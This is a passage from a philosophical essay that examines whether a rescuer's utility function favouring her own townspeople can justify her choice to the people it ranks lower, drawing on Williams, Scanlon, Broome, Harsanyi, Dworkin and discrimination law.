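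Parfit's criticism also has gaps. A preference for red-haired people isn't one of the cases he calls irrational "in the clearest way", because hair colour is not a position, though he could still say that hair colour is no reason for the preference. And he allows that someone who cares about nobody else, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The Within-a-Mile Altruist could therefore escape this criticism by ceasing to care about the people inside the mile. The flood victims near his house would then be worse off, and nobody further away would be better off. So arbitrariness can't be the only thing wrong with ranking people.

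### Whether an arbitrary preference needs a reason

Ahmed accepts Parfit's description of the Tuesday man but denies that the man is irrational. Ahmed himself prefers avocado to broccoli and can give no reason for it. Pointing this out wouldn't change his preference, and he doesn't see why it should, because having no reason to keep a preference is different from having a reason to give it up.

The philosopher Richard Chappell's distinction between tastes and reflective preferences weakens this comparison. After he sided with Parfit in a blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), a reader asked whether it was then irrational to prefer redheads to blondes. Chappell answered that tastes are facts about what someone's experiences are like and aren't open to rational criticism, but that what someone prefers on reflection is a separate matter. A taste for avocado gives you a good reason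 to order one. If the rescuer finds red hair attractive, she likewise has a reason to look at red-haired people, but none of that pleasure is at stake when she decides which way to row.

Chappell also tried to criticise unequal concern on grounds of coherence alone. His notion of coherence includes more than the axioms require. In his sense, a set of desires is more coherent when more general desires explain and support the particular ones, and when it treats like cases alike. Someone who values himself and his friends for their own sakes has to say why other people don't matter too. If he adds a general concern for human well-being, it explains his concern for his friends, which was previously just a set of separate attachments.

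Another reader took the argument further than Chappell wanted to, arguing that if leaving out other people is arbitrary, then so is leaving out other organisms, valuing happiness but not the other emotions, or valuing the features of organisms but not those of objects. On this view, the simplest preference would be to rank every outcome equally. Chappell replied that it depends on which distinctions we are prepared to accept as genuinely significant: "Some, surely, but not all." That seems right, but it means that his richer coherence depends on the same judgement as Broome's remedies. We have to know which cases are alike before we can ask anyone to treat them alike, and the rescuer thinks that a neighbour and a stranger are not alike.

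### Indy and Caligula

Sharon Street, a philosopher who holds that a person's reasons for action depend on their own values, defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes how she distinguishes two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight. His earlier selves arrange agony for the Tuesday self, who wakes up and tries to escape it. These selves are like several people fighting over one body, and we might object to how he treats the Tuesday self, much as we would if it were someone else.

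In the other version, the man doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy. By some quirk of evolution he goes through a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. Street argues that he looks less irrational once we picture him in detail.

Chappell thinks Indy looks reasonable only because he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped caring about pain. His preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on the date. To test this, Chappell has Indy choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, the machine would make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he would feel the pain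 fully instead of becoming detached from it. If Indy picks Wednesday, he is sensibly avoiding the greater suffering, but he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

Both answers are consistent. Chappell's case against the second rests on an intuition about suffering that Street could reject. Still, his diagnosis bears on people who discount others. Indy's detachment makes his own Tuesdays less bad, which gives him some excuse for caring less about them. But the rescuer's detachment from outsiders did not make drowning any less bad for the three in the water, however vividly we imagine her state of mind and however coherent it is.

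The philosopher Allan Gibbard describes a worse case, an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street accepts that such a person is possible, and that he need not be making a mistake by the standards of his own values. In the rescuer's formula, he gives everyone else's welfare a weight of −1. He treats like cases alike among his victims, without favouring townspeople over outsiders or red hair over dark, and without making exceptions for Tuesdays or for people within a mile.

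A Humean needn't accept that a consistent utility function has any authority over how its owner may treat people. If consistency gave it that authority, a consistent Caligula's utility function would have as much as anyone's. Caligula's victims can hate what he values and lock him up without first finding a contradiction in his values.

### Holding a discounter to her own rule

Consistency is more useful against people who have defended themselves with a general claim. Suppose three of the rescuer's neighbours are visiting a town upriver when it floods. That town's rescuer also has a w of 4 for his own people. He can reach either one of his own people or the three visitors, and since 4 is greater than 3, he leaves the visitors to drown. The first rescuer says the second did wrong.

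If she has told the sister that people may put their own town first, she has to withdraw her complaint about him or give up her defence of herself, because he did what she did, for the same reason and by the same arithmetic.

She could say instead that she never meant to speak for other towns. Her own formula scores the three visitors at 12 and the man upriver's neighbour at 1, so she can say he made the wrong trip without contradicting herself. But she is now claiming that her town comes first whoever is rowing. People upriver have no reason so far to believe that, and she can no longer defend herself by saying that anybody would look after their own. "My utility function gives my townspeople more weight" could have meant either of these things, and she didn't have to choose between them until the second flood.

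Her third option, familiar from Maurice and the calendar, is to say that rescuers may put their own town first except when her own town would lose by it. No axiom forbids this exception, and some utility function will fit it. But she has to state it aloud, and the sister can repeat it to anyone who found the original rule appealing.

None of this applies to a rescuer who accepts her rule when it goes against her. If she were in the water upriver with two friends from home, and a man in a boat could save either the three of them or his neighbour, she would tell him to save his neighbour. The sister may well think better of her for that and still think he should save the three.

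## Whether an agent's own desires can justify an action to that agent

Suppose the rescuer stops trying to persuade the sister and asks only whether she herself had a reason to go to her neighbour. She knows what caused her to go and wants to know what counted in favour of going, even if that reason applied to nobody else. The Humean view, which ties reasons to what the agent cares about, gives her the best chance of finding one.

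### Owen Wingrave and the army

Bernard Williams defends a view of this kind in *Internal and external reasons*. He discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist.

The claim that Owen has a reason to enlist is true in what Williams calls the internal sense only if enlisting would serve some motive Owen has, whereas it can be true in the external sense whatever his motives are. Owen's family mean it externally, since they wouldn't withdraw it if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist.

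Williams argues that external claims are probably all false, or else confused. If something is a reason, people must sometimes act on it, so it must be able to help explain what they do. The fact that there was a reason for Owen to enlist couldn't by itself explain his enlisting, since it was supposedly true even while he was refusing. He would have to come to believe it. But once he believes that his family's honour is a reason to enlist, he has a motive to do so, and the internal claim is true of him as well.

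So the family have to explain how Owen should come to believe he has a reason to join the army. A stirring speech might persuade him, but it could equally persuade him to do something foolish. They need him to reach the belief by considering the matter correctly, which Williams takes to mean that rational deliberation would give Owen the motive whatever he wanted to begin with. Williams can't see how it could, because Owen has no motive to deliberate from. If Owen could reason from things he already cares about to joining the army, he already had an internal reason to join.

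A believer in external reasons can reply that Owen might be right to change his mind even if no reasoning from his present motives would lead him to. This reply applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because Williams counts a great deal as deliberation, including imagining what an outcome would be like. He also says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion.

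Unlike Owen, the rescuer has a motive for what she did. Williams counts loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as motives, along with desires, and none of them has to be selfish. Her attachment to her town is one such motive, and the trip served it, so she had a reason to go. Her colleague with a w of 1 doesn't have that reason. His only reason to save the neighbour is the one he has to save anybody.

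This is not a full defence, even to the rescuer herself. She could be mistaken about having the reason. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His desire and belief explain why he drinks it, but he has no reason to drink petrol. If the man in the water had been a stranger in a neighbour's coat, the rescuer's loyalty would likewise have given her no reason to go to him. She could also have had a stronger reason to do something else. Her formula scores each outsider at 1, so she also cares about the three and had a reason to go to them.

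### Dancing at the party

Humeans disagree about whether caring more about her neighbour gave her a stronger reason to save him. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, starts with two people invited to the same party. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and they differ only in what they like. Schroeder understands the Humean theory as the claim that psychology explains every reason the way it explains Ronnie's.

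On his version, the desire is a background condition. A spark can't start a fire without oxygen, but an investigator who wants to know how the fire started looks for the spark. Similarly, Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, and his liking for dancing allows that fact to be a reason for him. Bedke's *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?* sets out the relation more exactly. A fact R is a reason for Ronnie to do A because R helps explain why doing A makes p, something he wants, more likely. Here R is the fact that there will be dancing, A is going to the party, and p is that Ronnie dances.

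For the rescuer, R is the fact that the man in the water comes from her town, A is rowing to him, and p is that her townspeople survive. Her colleague wants as many people as possible to survive, whoever they are. The man's hometown doesn't help explain why saving him would serve that aim, so it isn't a reason for the colleague to row to him.

If someone asks Ronnie why he is going, he can say "there'll be dancing". The rescuer can likewise say "he was from my town". So even on a theory that makes all reasons depend on desires, her reason is a fact about the man she saved. Her utility function at most describes the background condition, which is how much she cares.

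To claim that w measures how strong her reason was, she needs a theory that Schroeder calls Proportionalism. It holds that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the act promotes that desire. With both rescues equally certain, her reasons would then favour her neighbour by 4 to 3. Schroeder rejects Proportionalism. He thinks a weak desire can support a weighty reason, and that virtue involves desiring the right things to the right degree. If he is right, w could accurately measure how much more she cared about her neighbour even though she had more reason to save the three.

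Schroeder has a motive for allowing reasons that need only a weak desire and only a slight contribution to satisfying it. Many people think that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, but if all reasons depend on desires, it is hard to see how anything could be a reason for everyone. Schroeder lists three conclusions philosophers have drawn. J. L. Mackie held that nothing is really wrong, Gilbert Harman that wrongness is relative to the people who have reasons to act accordingly, and Philippa Foot that wrongness has no necessary connection with reasons. Schroeder hopes to avoid all three, because people with very different concerns might share reasons that need so little.

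### Turning on radios

Warren Quinn thought that desires, as many Humeans understand them, are the wrong kind of thing to give anyone a reason. Smithies and Weiss quote his best-known example in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. A man is in "a strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on the radios. It might help explain why he turned on a particular radio, but it "does not make the act sensible".

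If a utility function only records choices, the radio man has one that scores a radio higher when it is on, and he maximises it by turning radios on. The rescuer could be like him. Suppose she rows towards townspeople whenever she sees them in the water, but feels no fondness or loyalty and has no fear of what the town would say. Her logbook would fit a w of 4 as well as anyone's. By Quinn's reasoning, the function would not give even her a reason to row out.

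Smithies and Weiss agree that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but they think he has no desire to do so either, so they don't conclude that desires never give reasons. They imagine him reflecting that he doesn't feel like listening, takes no pleasure in working the switch, and would benefit nobody. They hold that you have a reason to do something only if reflection alone could make it rational for you to believe that you have one. The radio man would have to learn about his disposition by watching himself, much as a rescuer might learn whom she favours by reading her own logbook. Even then, being disposed to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it.

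On their account, a desire gives us a reason only because it disposes us to feel attracted to one prospect or averse to another. A rescuer who loves her town therefore has a reason to favor its residents, though other reasons can outweigh it. Someone who feels joy whenever a red-haired person survives has the same kind of reason to favor red-haired people.

Schroeder can grant that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios, but one of very low weight. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, replies instead that Quinn considers a single desire in isolation, whereas human beings have a great many desires, in stable and complicated patterns. Lenman imagines someone who wants the radio on because he expects to enjoy the music. This man wants to do things that lead to pleasure later, he knows he might regret a life without any, and he would hate to become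 the sort of joyless person nobody likes. These additions mention only his beliefs and desires, yet turning on the radio now makes sense. Lenman suggests that reasons are how such patterns appear to the person who has them.

It isn't clear that the pattern is what makes the desire seem sensible, since the additions are about pleasure, regret and being liked, which most people already think worth caring about. If we instead gave the radio man thirty more desires about switches and dials, all stable and connected, he would seem more obsessed but hardly more sensible. A Humean can answer that we find his desires strange only because so few people share them. Either way, a single number conveys the rescuer's reason poorly. If her attachment to the town makes sense to us, it is because of the friendships, funerals and shared winters that go with it, and w omits all of these.

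### A saucer of mud

The mud in Lenman's title comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Someone says he wants a saucer of mud, and Anscombe asks what is desirable about having one. *On Desiring the Desirable* reports her view that a person has to see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong that the mud has this good, but what he sees in it must be a real form of good. If he insists that he just wants the mud and there is no more to say, she thinks he has deprived the word "want" of its meaning.

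Lenman thinks the difficulty in understanding a man who says he wants a saucer of mud is mostly grammatical. "I want a fish" means something different in a restaurant than on a riverbank with a rod, and we can tell which is meant because we know what people usually do with fish. We don't know what people do with saucers of mud. But if the man says he wants someone to bring a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we understand him perfectly, and that is how we know he is weird. Lenman grants that people mostly want things for their desirable features, but he sees those features as "the children rather than the parents" of our stable habits of wanting and liking.

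He convincingly argues that we can understand a desire to "save one red-haired person rather than three others". But Anscombe's question is still worth asking the rescuer as a request for a reason. She can say that going to her neighbour was desirable because a man would live, but three people would have lived if she had made the other trip. She therefore has to describe something desirable about his survival that made up the difference. A w of 4 measures how large she took that difference to be, but it doesn't describe what was desirable.

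### Features of what people want

T. M. Scanlon goes further and denies that desires are a source of reasons at all. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, a paper on his view, quotes his summary of what philosophers usually believe, that desires move us to act and that we have reasons to act because doing so would fulfil them. Scanlon rejects both claims. On his view, reasons come from the features of what we want. If the rescuer comes home cold and wants a bath, her reason to take one is that it would warm her up.

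Parfit held a similar view, which explains his verdict on the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The reason to choose the milder operation on Wednesday is that the other one will hurt much more, and the man has that reason whether or not he cares about it now. Likewise, the reason to row to the three was that they would otherwise drown, and anyone with the boat would have had that reason. The rescuer's greater concern for her neighbour did not by itself give her more reason to go to him. If she had more reason, it must have come from some feature of him or of their relationship.

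Humeans can point back to Ronnie and Bradley, who are invited to the same party with the same dancing. The features of the party can't explain why only one of them has a reason to go. Scanlon's side can answer that Ronnie will enjoy it and Bradley won't, and that anyone has a reason to do what they will enjoy. This answer explains the party case well, but it explains the rescuer's case less well because she didn't go out on the river to enjoy herself.

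The Tuesday man is also less of a problem for Humeans than he first appears. When Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone, so a Humean who lets reasons depend on future desires as well as present ones can say he has a reason now to avoid it. But this works only because the later desires are his own. The three in the water wanted very much to live, but that gives the rescuer a Humean reason to save them only if she cares about them or about what people like them want.

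If a rescuer scored outsiders at 0 and could not come to care about them however long she reflected, Scanlon and Parfit would say that she had a reason to save the three and failed to respond to it. Williams would say that she had no such reason. Schroeder would look for some other desire, perhaps a faint one, that saving them would have promoted. The rescuer in our case does care about the three, so she and everyone in this dispute can agree that she had a reason to go to them.

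### Wanting the end and taking the means

She might defend herself by reasoning that she wanted above all to save her neighbour, that rowing to him was the only way to do it, and that she therefore had to row to him. The "had to" relies on the principle that we must take the means to our ends, which philosophers call the instrumental principle. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard argues that unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to the ends we have.

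Much of her case is against the Humean account of the principle. If a person's end is just whatever she is most strongly moved to pursue, a rescuer who turns back halfway no longer has the end, so she can't have failed to take the means to it. Piper objected in much the same way to inferring new priorities from every lapse. The rescuer has fallen short only if her end still binds her when her motivation flags, and a mere want doesn't seem able to do that. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes a similar tendency to suppose that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to ends that one merely happens to desire. For example, someone who idly fancies a midnight swim has not failed at anything if he stays in bed.

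A Humean can accept much of this and give up the principle. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, holds that any norm of instrumental reason must pass two tests: we can reasonably expect people to meet it, and they can violate it. He argues that some versions pass one test and some the other, but none passes both. He suggests that reason contains no such norm and offers an account based on desire instead. Schroeder likewise denies that Ronnie needs some more basic reason to fulfil his desires. In his view, having the right sort of psychology is just what it is for the dancing to be a reason for Ronnie.

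On these replies the rescuer still has her reason, but on Finlay's she can't say that she "had to" act, because rationality doesn't require her to take the means to her end. On Korsgaard's view the requirement is genuine, but only if there are ends that we ought to have.

### Giving up the end

Broome, whose argument about Maurice's holidays came up earlier, does think that rationality contains an instrumental requirement. Broome, in *Rationality*, formulates it with some care. Rationality requires of you that, if

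- you intend an end,
- you believe that without a certain means the end would not come about, and
- you believe that the means won't happen unless you intend it,

then you intend the means. The last belief matters because if the rescuer thinks a colleague is already fetching her neighbour, she needn't intend to fetch him herself.

The word "requires" governs the whole conditional. Suppose the rescuer knows that putting her town first tonight means rowing to her neighbour, and that nobody else will go. Let E stand for her intending to put her town first and M for her intending to row to him. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the requirement:

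Narrow scope: if E, then rationality requires M.

Wide scope: rationality requires that (if E, then M).

On the narrow reading, E is enough to show that rationality requires her to intend the trip. On Broome's wide reading it isn't, because she can comply in any of three ways:

| Intends to put her town first | Intends to row to her neighbour | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
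| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

(In the third row she goes to him for some other reason, perhaps because she promised his mother.) Jonathan Way, who defends a version of the wide-scope approach, says the requirement is either to intend the means or not to intend the end. So the rescuer is rationally required only to favour her town or stop intending to, and the sister could recommend the second option without asking her to be any less rational.

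*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* shows why the difference matters with the example "If you want to poison your wealthy aunt, you ought to use cyanide." Suppose you do want to poison her. On the narrow reading, it follows that you ought to give her cyanide, which is plainly false. The wide reading blocks this inference because you can also comply by giving up your desire to poison her.

But some people may be unable to give up an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes someone who can stay in power only by killing a rival, and who can't change either his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires the killing. He can then comply with the requirement to intend the necessary means to his ends only by intending to kill his rival. If we ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what we ought, then he ought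 to intend the killing, the kind of conclusion the wide reading was meant to avoid. A rescuer who couldn't stop putting her town first would be in the same position.

Broome partly answers this by separating what rationality requires from what we have reason to do. In his example, your hotel is on fire and you can escape only by jumping from the window, but you don't know about the fire. Your reasons require you to jump, yet it would be odd to call you rational for intending to. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he looks for an argument that we always have a reason to do what rationality requires, and finds none satisfactory. So even if an immovable loyalty left the rescuer only one rational course, she would need a further argument that she had a reason to take it.

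Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, suspects that the underlying disagreement is about what requirements of rationality govern. He takes them to govern the processes by which people move from one state of mind to another, while he thinks Broome takes them to govern the states. If they govern states, Kolodny says, the debate over scope is sterile. On a process view, perhaps a rescuer who still intends to put her town first has only one proper next step. That would settle how she should reason from her end, but she could reason flawlessly from an end she should never have adopted.

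### What "not up for grabs" gets right

The slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs" is correct as a claim about decision theory, which gives no reason to prefer a w of 4 to a w of 1. It is also correct that the function shouldn't be changed in the middle of a calculation. If the rescuer quietly lowers w until she gets a better answer, she is no longer finding out what follows from her values.

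On Nesov's reading, the utility function is part of the problem statement, so the agent can't change it. Like the man who can't give up power, she has a fixed end and can comply only by taking the means to it. But her end is fixed because whoever wrote the problem fixed it. The rescuer on the river has no such restriction and can reconsider how much her town should count, at least before the next flood.

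The Humean view doesn't restrict her either. Williams says we should not think of a person's motives "as statically given". Reflection can expose a false belief behind a desire, and picturing an outcome more concretely can make the desire for it disappear. If the rescuer spends an afternoon with the sister, hears what the drowned man was like, and finds that she no longer wants to put her town so far ahead, she has broken no rule of practical reasoning, and Williams would count what happened that afternoon as an example of such reasoning.

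An end can be open to criticism even if it isn't irrational. Williams thinks we can sensibly call people inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, among other things, when they are unmoved by what we think should move them. He objects only to also calling them irrational, which he considers "bluff" once the charge no longer rests on anything they care about. Broome makes a similar point about Hume's willingness to destroy the world to spare his finger. He takes Hume to mean that this preference breaks no requirement of rationality, and assumes Hume recognised that he had a strong reason not to have it.

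## Justifying unequal weights to the people ranked low

Suppose the rescuer did have a reason of her own to go to her neighbour. The drowned man's sister still wants a reason that she could recognise as one, and she can show that the rescuer's utility function doesn't supply it by writing down her own. She comes from the same village as the three who drowned, and her function is

S = 4 × (villagers saved) + (others saved)

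In the next flood, the sister has the boat. She can reach either one villager or three townspeople, one of whom is the rescuer. Her utility function assigns the villager a score of 4 and the three townspeople together a score of 3, so she saves the villager and leaves the rescuer in the water, citing her utility function as the justification.

The rescuer will probably feel that the sister has given her no reason why she should be the one to drown, but she gave the sister no reason in her brother's case either. If citing a utility function justifies an act to the people it harms, each woman has justified herself to the other and neither can complain. Both can be telling the truth about their functions, so neither can answer the other by citing hers again.

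They might try adding everyone's weights together. Suppose the town has 2,000 people and the village has 1,000, and everyone gives each person on their own side a weight of 4 and each person on the other side a weight of 1. A townsperson then gets 2,000 × 4 + 1,000 × 1 = 9,000, and a villager gets 2,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 4 = 6,000. A villager's life counts for two-thirds as much as a townsperson's only because fewer people live in the village. The totals also rise for a side that is more partial to its own members. If the villagers gave one another a weight of 40 instead of 4, each would get 42,000, compared with 9,000 for a townsperson.

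### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon, who denies that desires are a source of reasons, proposed a different way to settle such disputes, which he calls contractualism, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He suggests that an act is wrong if it breaks rules for everyone's behaviour that no one could reasonably reject, supposing that they were all well informed, under no pressure, and looking for rules they could agree on. Without pressure, no one can win by holding out longer than someone in a weaker position, so it doesn't matter who has the boat. What counts as reasonable depends on the shared aim of finding rules. For instance, it would be unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

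"I value you less" must be stated as a general rule before anyone can test it. The obvious rule is that rescuers may leave a person behind if they value someone else within reach more. Scanlon looks first at the people who would do worst under a rule, since they are the most likely to have good grounds for rejecting it. Here those are people whom nobody nearby values much, such as newcomers and people without friends. They could be left to die in any flood, and they could do little to prevent it. If rescuers needed a better reason than this, popular people would lose an advantage but would be no worse off than everyone else. Newcomers and people without friends therefore have strong grounds for rejecting the rule.

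The rescuer's formula is less extreme than that rule. Scanlon says that people could reasonably reject an argument that gave their well-being no weight, but the rescuer gives each villager a weight of 1. She could propose a better rule, that people may give some priority to those with whom they share a life. Nearly everyone shares a life with someone and would benefit from receiving this priority, so the sister may find the rule hard to reject. The sister could still ask whether living in the same town counts as sharing a life, and how much priority it justifies.

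It is less clear that she can object that the rescuer saved one person instead of three. Scanlon compares people's losses one at a time, and each of the three lost no more than the neighbour would have lost. He leaves open how totals enter the argument. But she can object to the weight without mentioning the other two. If her brother had been alone in the water, and the rescuer could have reached either him or the neighbour equally well, the formula would still have sent the boat to the neighbour every time.

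Scanlon's test also applies to a rescuer who accepts her own rule when it goes against her, and who would tell a man upriver to save his neighbour instead of her. Scanlon treats imagining yourself in someone else's position as only a rough guide. He asks whether people could reasonably reject a rule, rather than whether they could reasonably accept it, because unusually self-sacrificing people may willingly accept a severe hardship that others could reasonably refuse. The rescuer's readiness to drown shows that she is sincere, but the brother still has grounds for complaint.

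The test depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. The rescuer may think it unreasonable to ask her to treat her neighbours as strangers, while the sister thinks it unreasonable to ask anyone to drown for the sake of that attachment. Scanlon admits that he describes reasonableness without explaining it in other terms. The test won't settle every argument about which reasons are good enough, but it requires each woman to offer a reason that could be part of a rule for both of them.

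It also assumes that they want to justify themselves. Scanlon thinks most people want this quite strongly, although self-interest and self-deception easily deflect them. An ideally consistent Caligula may not want it at all. Harsanyi accepts a similar limit on his own theory in another chapter of the same book. He thinks rational argument can show only what you must do if you want an impartially sympathetic observer to approve of your conduct.

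### Preferences that Harsanyi and Dworkin leave out

Harsanyi's theorem combines people's utilities in a weighted sum but doesn't set the weights. One way he makes them equal is to add an axiom that the social welfare function, the formula that combines everyone's utilities, must treat individuals equally. The villagers' utilities then count as much as those of the same number of townspeople. But these utilities represent people's preferences, which can include a preference that others do badly.

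Bernard Williams imagined a small minority that most citizens despise so much that they dislike even knowing it is there. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) uses this case to show how adding up utilities can favour removing the minority. Suppose ten people would each lose 1,000 units of utility if expelled from a town, and the other 10,001 residents, all hostile to them, would each gain 1 unit. Expulsion would then raise total utility by 1 unit, even though the calculation gives everyone's utility equal weight.

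Harsanyi avoids this result by excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation. He had already set aside preferences that rest on factual mistakes or careless reasoning, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". We should still count his wish for a dry house, but not his wish that the minority lose theirs.

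This excludes Caligula's wishes but not the rescuer's, because she bears the villagers no ill will and is glad when they survive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude more. As the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that a calculation in which everyone counts for one should leave out external preferences, because including them counts some people twice.

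Suppose a town council has one pump for two flooded houses. One belongs to a woman born in the town and the other to a newcomer, and each would gain 10 from the pump. Ten neighbours would each gain 1 from knowing that the woman had it. If the council counts all these gains, giving her the pump scores 20 and giving it to the newcomer scores 10. Her wish for a dry house then has twice the effect of his because more people favour her, even if none of the neighbours is malicious.

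The rescuer's w is an external preference too, so a council following Dworkin wouldn't count it when deciding where to keep the boat. It would also ignore the sister's wish that her brother live, but it would count his own wish to live and any loss she herself would suffer. Dworkin is limiting what the council may count, not telling either woman to stop caring about other people.

### The objection from neutrality

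Both exclusions seem to go against the point of building a theory on preferences. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. A critic can ask what entitles Harsanyi to discard some of those wants because he disapproves of them. The council can no longer say that it merely adds up what people want, because it first decides which wants to count.

Someone who wants to count every preference can hope that the nasty ones will never outweigh the rest. R. M. Hare, another contributor to Sen and Williams's collection, conceded that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to be satisfied if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. He added that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire, and that moral principles for ordinary use needn't fit far-fetched cases. Chang replies that the desire doesn't have to be intense, because a large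 enough number of persecutors will outweigh the victims, however little each persecutor gains and however much each victim loses. This makes it hard to dismiss the objection as far-fetched, especially when there are few victims.

A better reply is to give up neutrality between preferences and keep neutrality between people, which is the kind Harsanyi argued for. He counts people's preferences out of goodwill towards those people, and counting a wish that others should suffer would use one person's standing against another's. On this account, the same goodwill is his reason to include the minority's wish to stay and to exclude the majority's wish to be rid of them.

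Dworkin's exclusion has a similar basis, but it also removes kind wishes, so it needs the further argument about double counting. Sen and Williams, the editors of the collection, give an example of the drawback. Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If we give more importance to the first desire because it concerns his own reading, we abandon welfarism, the view that only information about people's utilities matters when we judge how good a situation is.

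Sen rejected welfarism. He asked readers to compare two ways one person might gain at another's expense. In one, a government takes some of a rich person's wealth and gives it to someone poorer. In the other, it lets one person torture another for pleasure. Sen stipulated that the gains and losses in utility are the same in both cases, so a welfarist can't prefer either, but most people would think it matters that one involves torture.

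Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who defend welfarism, argue that if we judge policies by anything besides people's utilities, we must sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. Chang answers that we can follow unanimous preferences whenever they exist and exclude objectionable ones only when people's preferences conflict. Excluding the majority's hostility to the minority overrides no unanimous preference, because the ten people whom the majority want to expel would rather stay. He admits that rules like his violate some conditions that theorists often impose on social welfare functions, but considers those conditions too restrictive.

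Harsanyi and Dworkin therefore both base their exclusions on a moral premise about how people should count, which they bring to the calculation. A critic who rejects that premise will still think the exclusions unfairly favour some preferences. But counting every preference equally also needs a justification, and the fact that each preference is somebody's gives the ten little reason to accept their expulsion.

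### An employer's taste and an airline's passengers

Economists put objectionable preferences into utility functions all the time, without meaning to excuse them. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker gave some employers a "taste for discrimination". An employer with this taste acts as if hiring members of a certain group cost more than their wages. His utility might be

U = profit − d × (wages paid to members of that group)

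where d measures how strongly he dislikes employing them. Suppose d is 0.25, all workers are equally productive, and workers from other groups earn $20 an hour. Hiring someone from the disfavoured group at $16 feels to him like paying $16 + $4 = $20, so he will do it only at $16 or less. If all employers are like him, the group's members earn 20% less for the same work.

The taste also costs the employer money. If members of the group ask for $17 an hour and he pays someone else $20 instead, he gives up $3 an hour in profit. Becker thought that competition from less prejudiced employers would tend to put someone like him at a disadvantage.

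Becker's d merely represents the employer's preferences, as utility functions generally do in modern economics according to Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. A worker who asks why she earns $16 can learn from d that her employer dislikes hiring people like her, and perhaps how much. Even if this explanation is correct, it gives her a reason to complain rather than to accept the wage, so the employer can hardly justify the wage by citing d.

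An employer can make money by discriminating when its customers have a taste for discrimination. In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to Pan American World Airways as a flight attendant, and the airline turned him down because it hired only women for the job. American law forbade employers to discriminate by sex unless sex was "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. The trial court ruled that being a woman met this test. Passengers overwhelmingly preferred to be served by women, and a psychiatrist testified that passengers had particular psychological needs in the special environment of an airliner's cabin. The court also accepted that hiring only women was the best available way to screen out applicants likely to be unsatisfactory.

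The appeal court reversed this decision in *Celio Diaz, Jr. v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971). It could accept that passengers preferred women and that most men might be less soothing, because an airline's primary function is to carry people safely and nobody had suggested that male stewards would endanger that. Pan American already had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights. The judges thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether discrimination was valid, since Congress had passed the law largely to overcome those prejudices. They would consider customers' preferences only if the company couldn't otherwise perform its primary function. The airline could still consider whether a particular applicant, such as Diaz, was good at reassuring people.

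The passengers' preference is hard to place in Dworkin's scheme, and critics have doubted that there is a clear line between his two kinds of preference. A passenger who wants a woman to bring his coffee has a preference about both the service he gets and who should have the job. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit didn't have to classify this preference, because the judges could ask what the job required. They were interpreting a statute, so their decision doesn't settle how much such preferences matter morally. But it shows how a preference can be genuine, widespread and good for business without justifying the employer's decision to the applicant he rejected.

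### Friends and kin

The rescuer's formula could favour an agent's children, her compatriots, everyone within a mile, or members of her race, just as it could favour red-haired people instead of townspeople. Anyone who thinks an agent is justified in favouring some of these groups but not others has to look at the possible reasons for favouring each one.

The most familiar case is for favouring one's own family. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might be pleased to find a principle that permits him to save her. Williams thought the man would have "one thought too many" if he reasoned that she was his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. She might have hoped that he would be moved simply by the thought that she was his wife.

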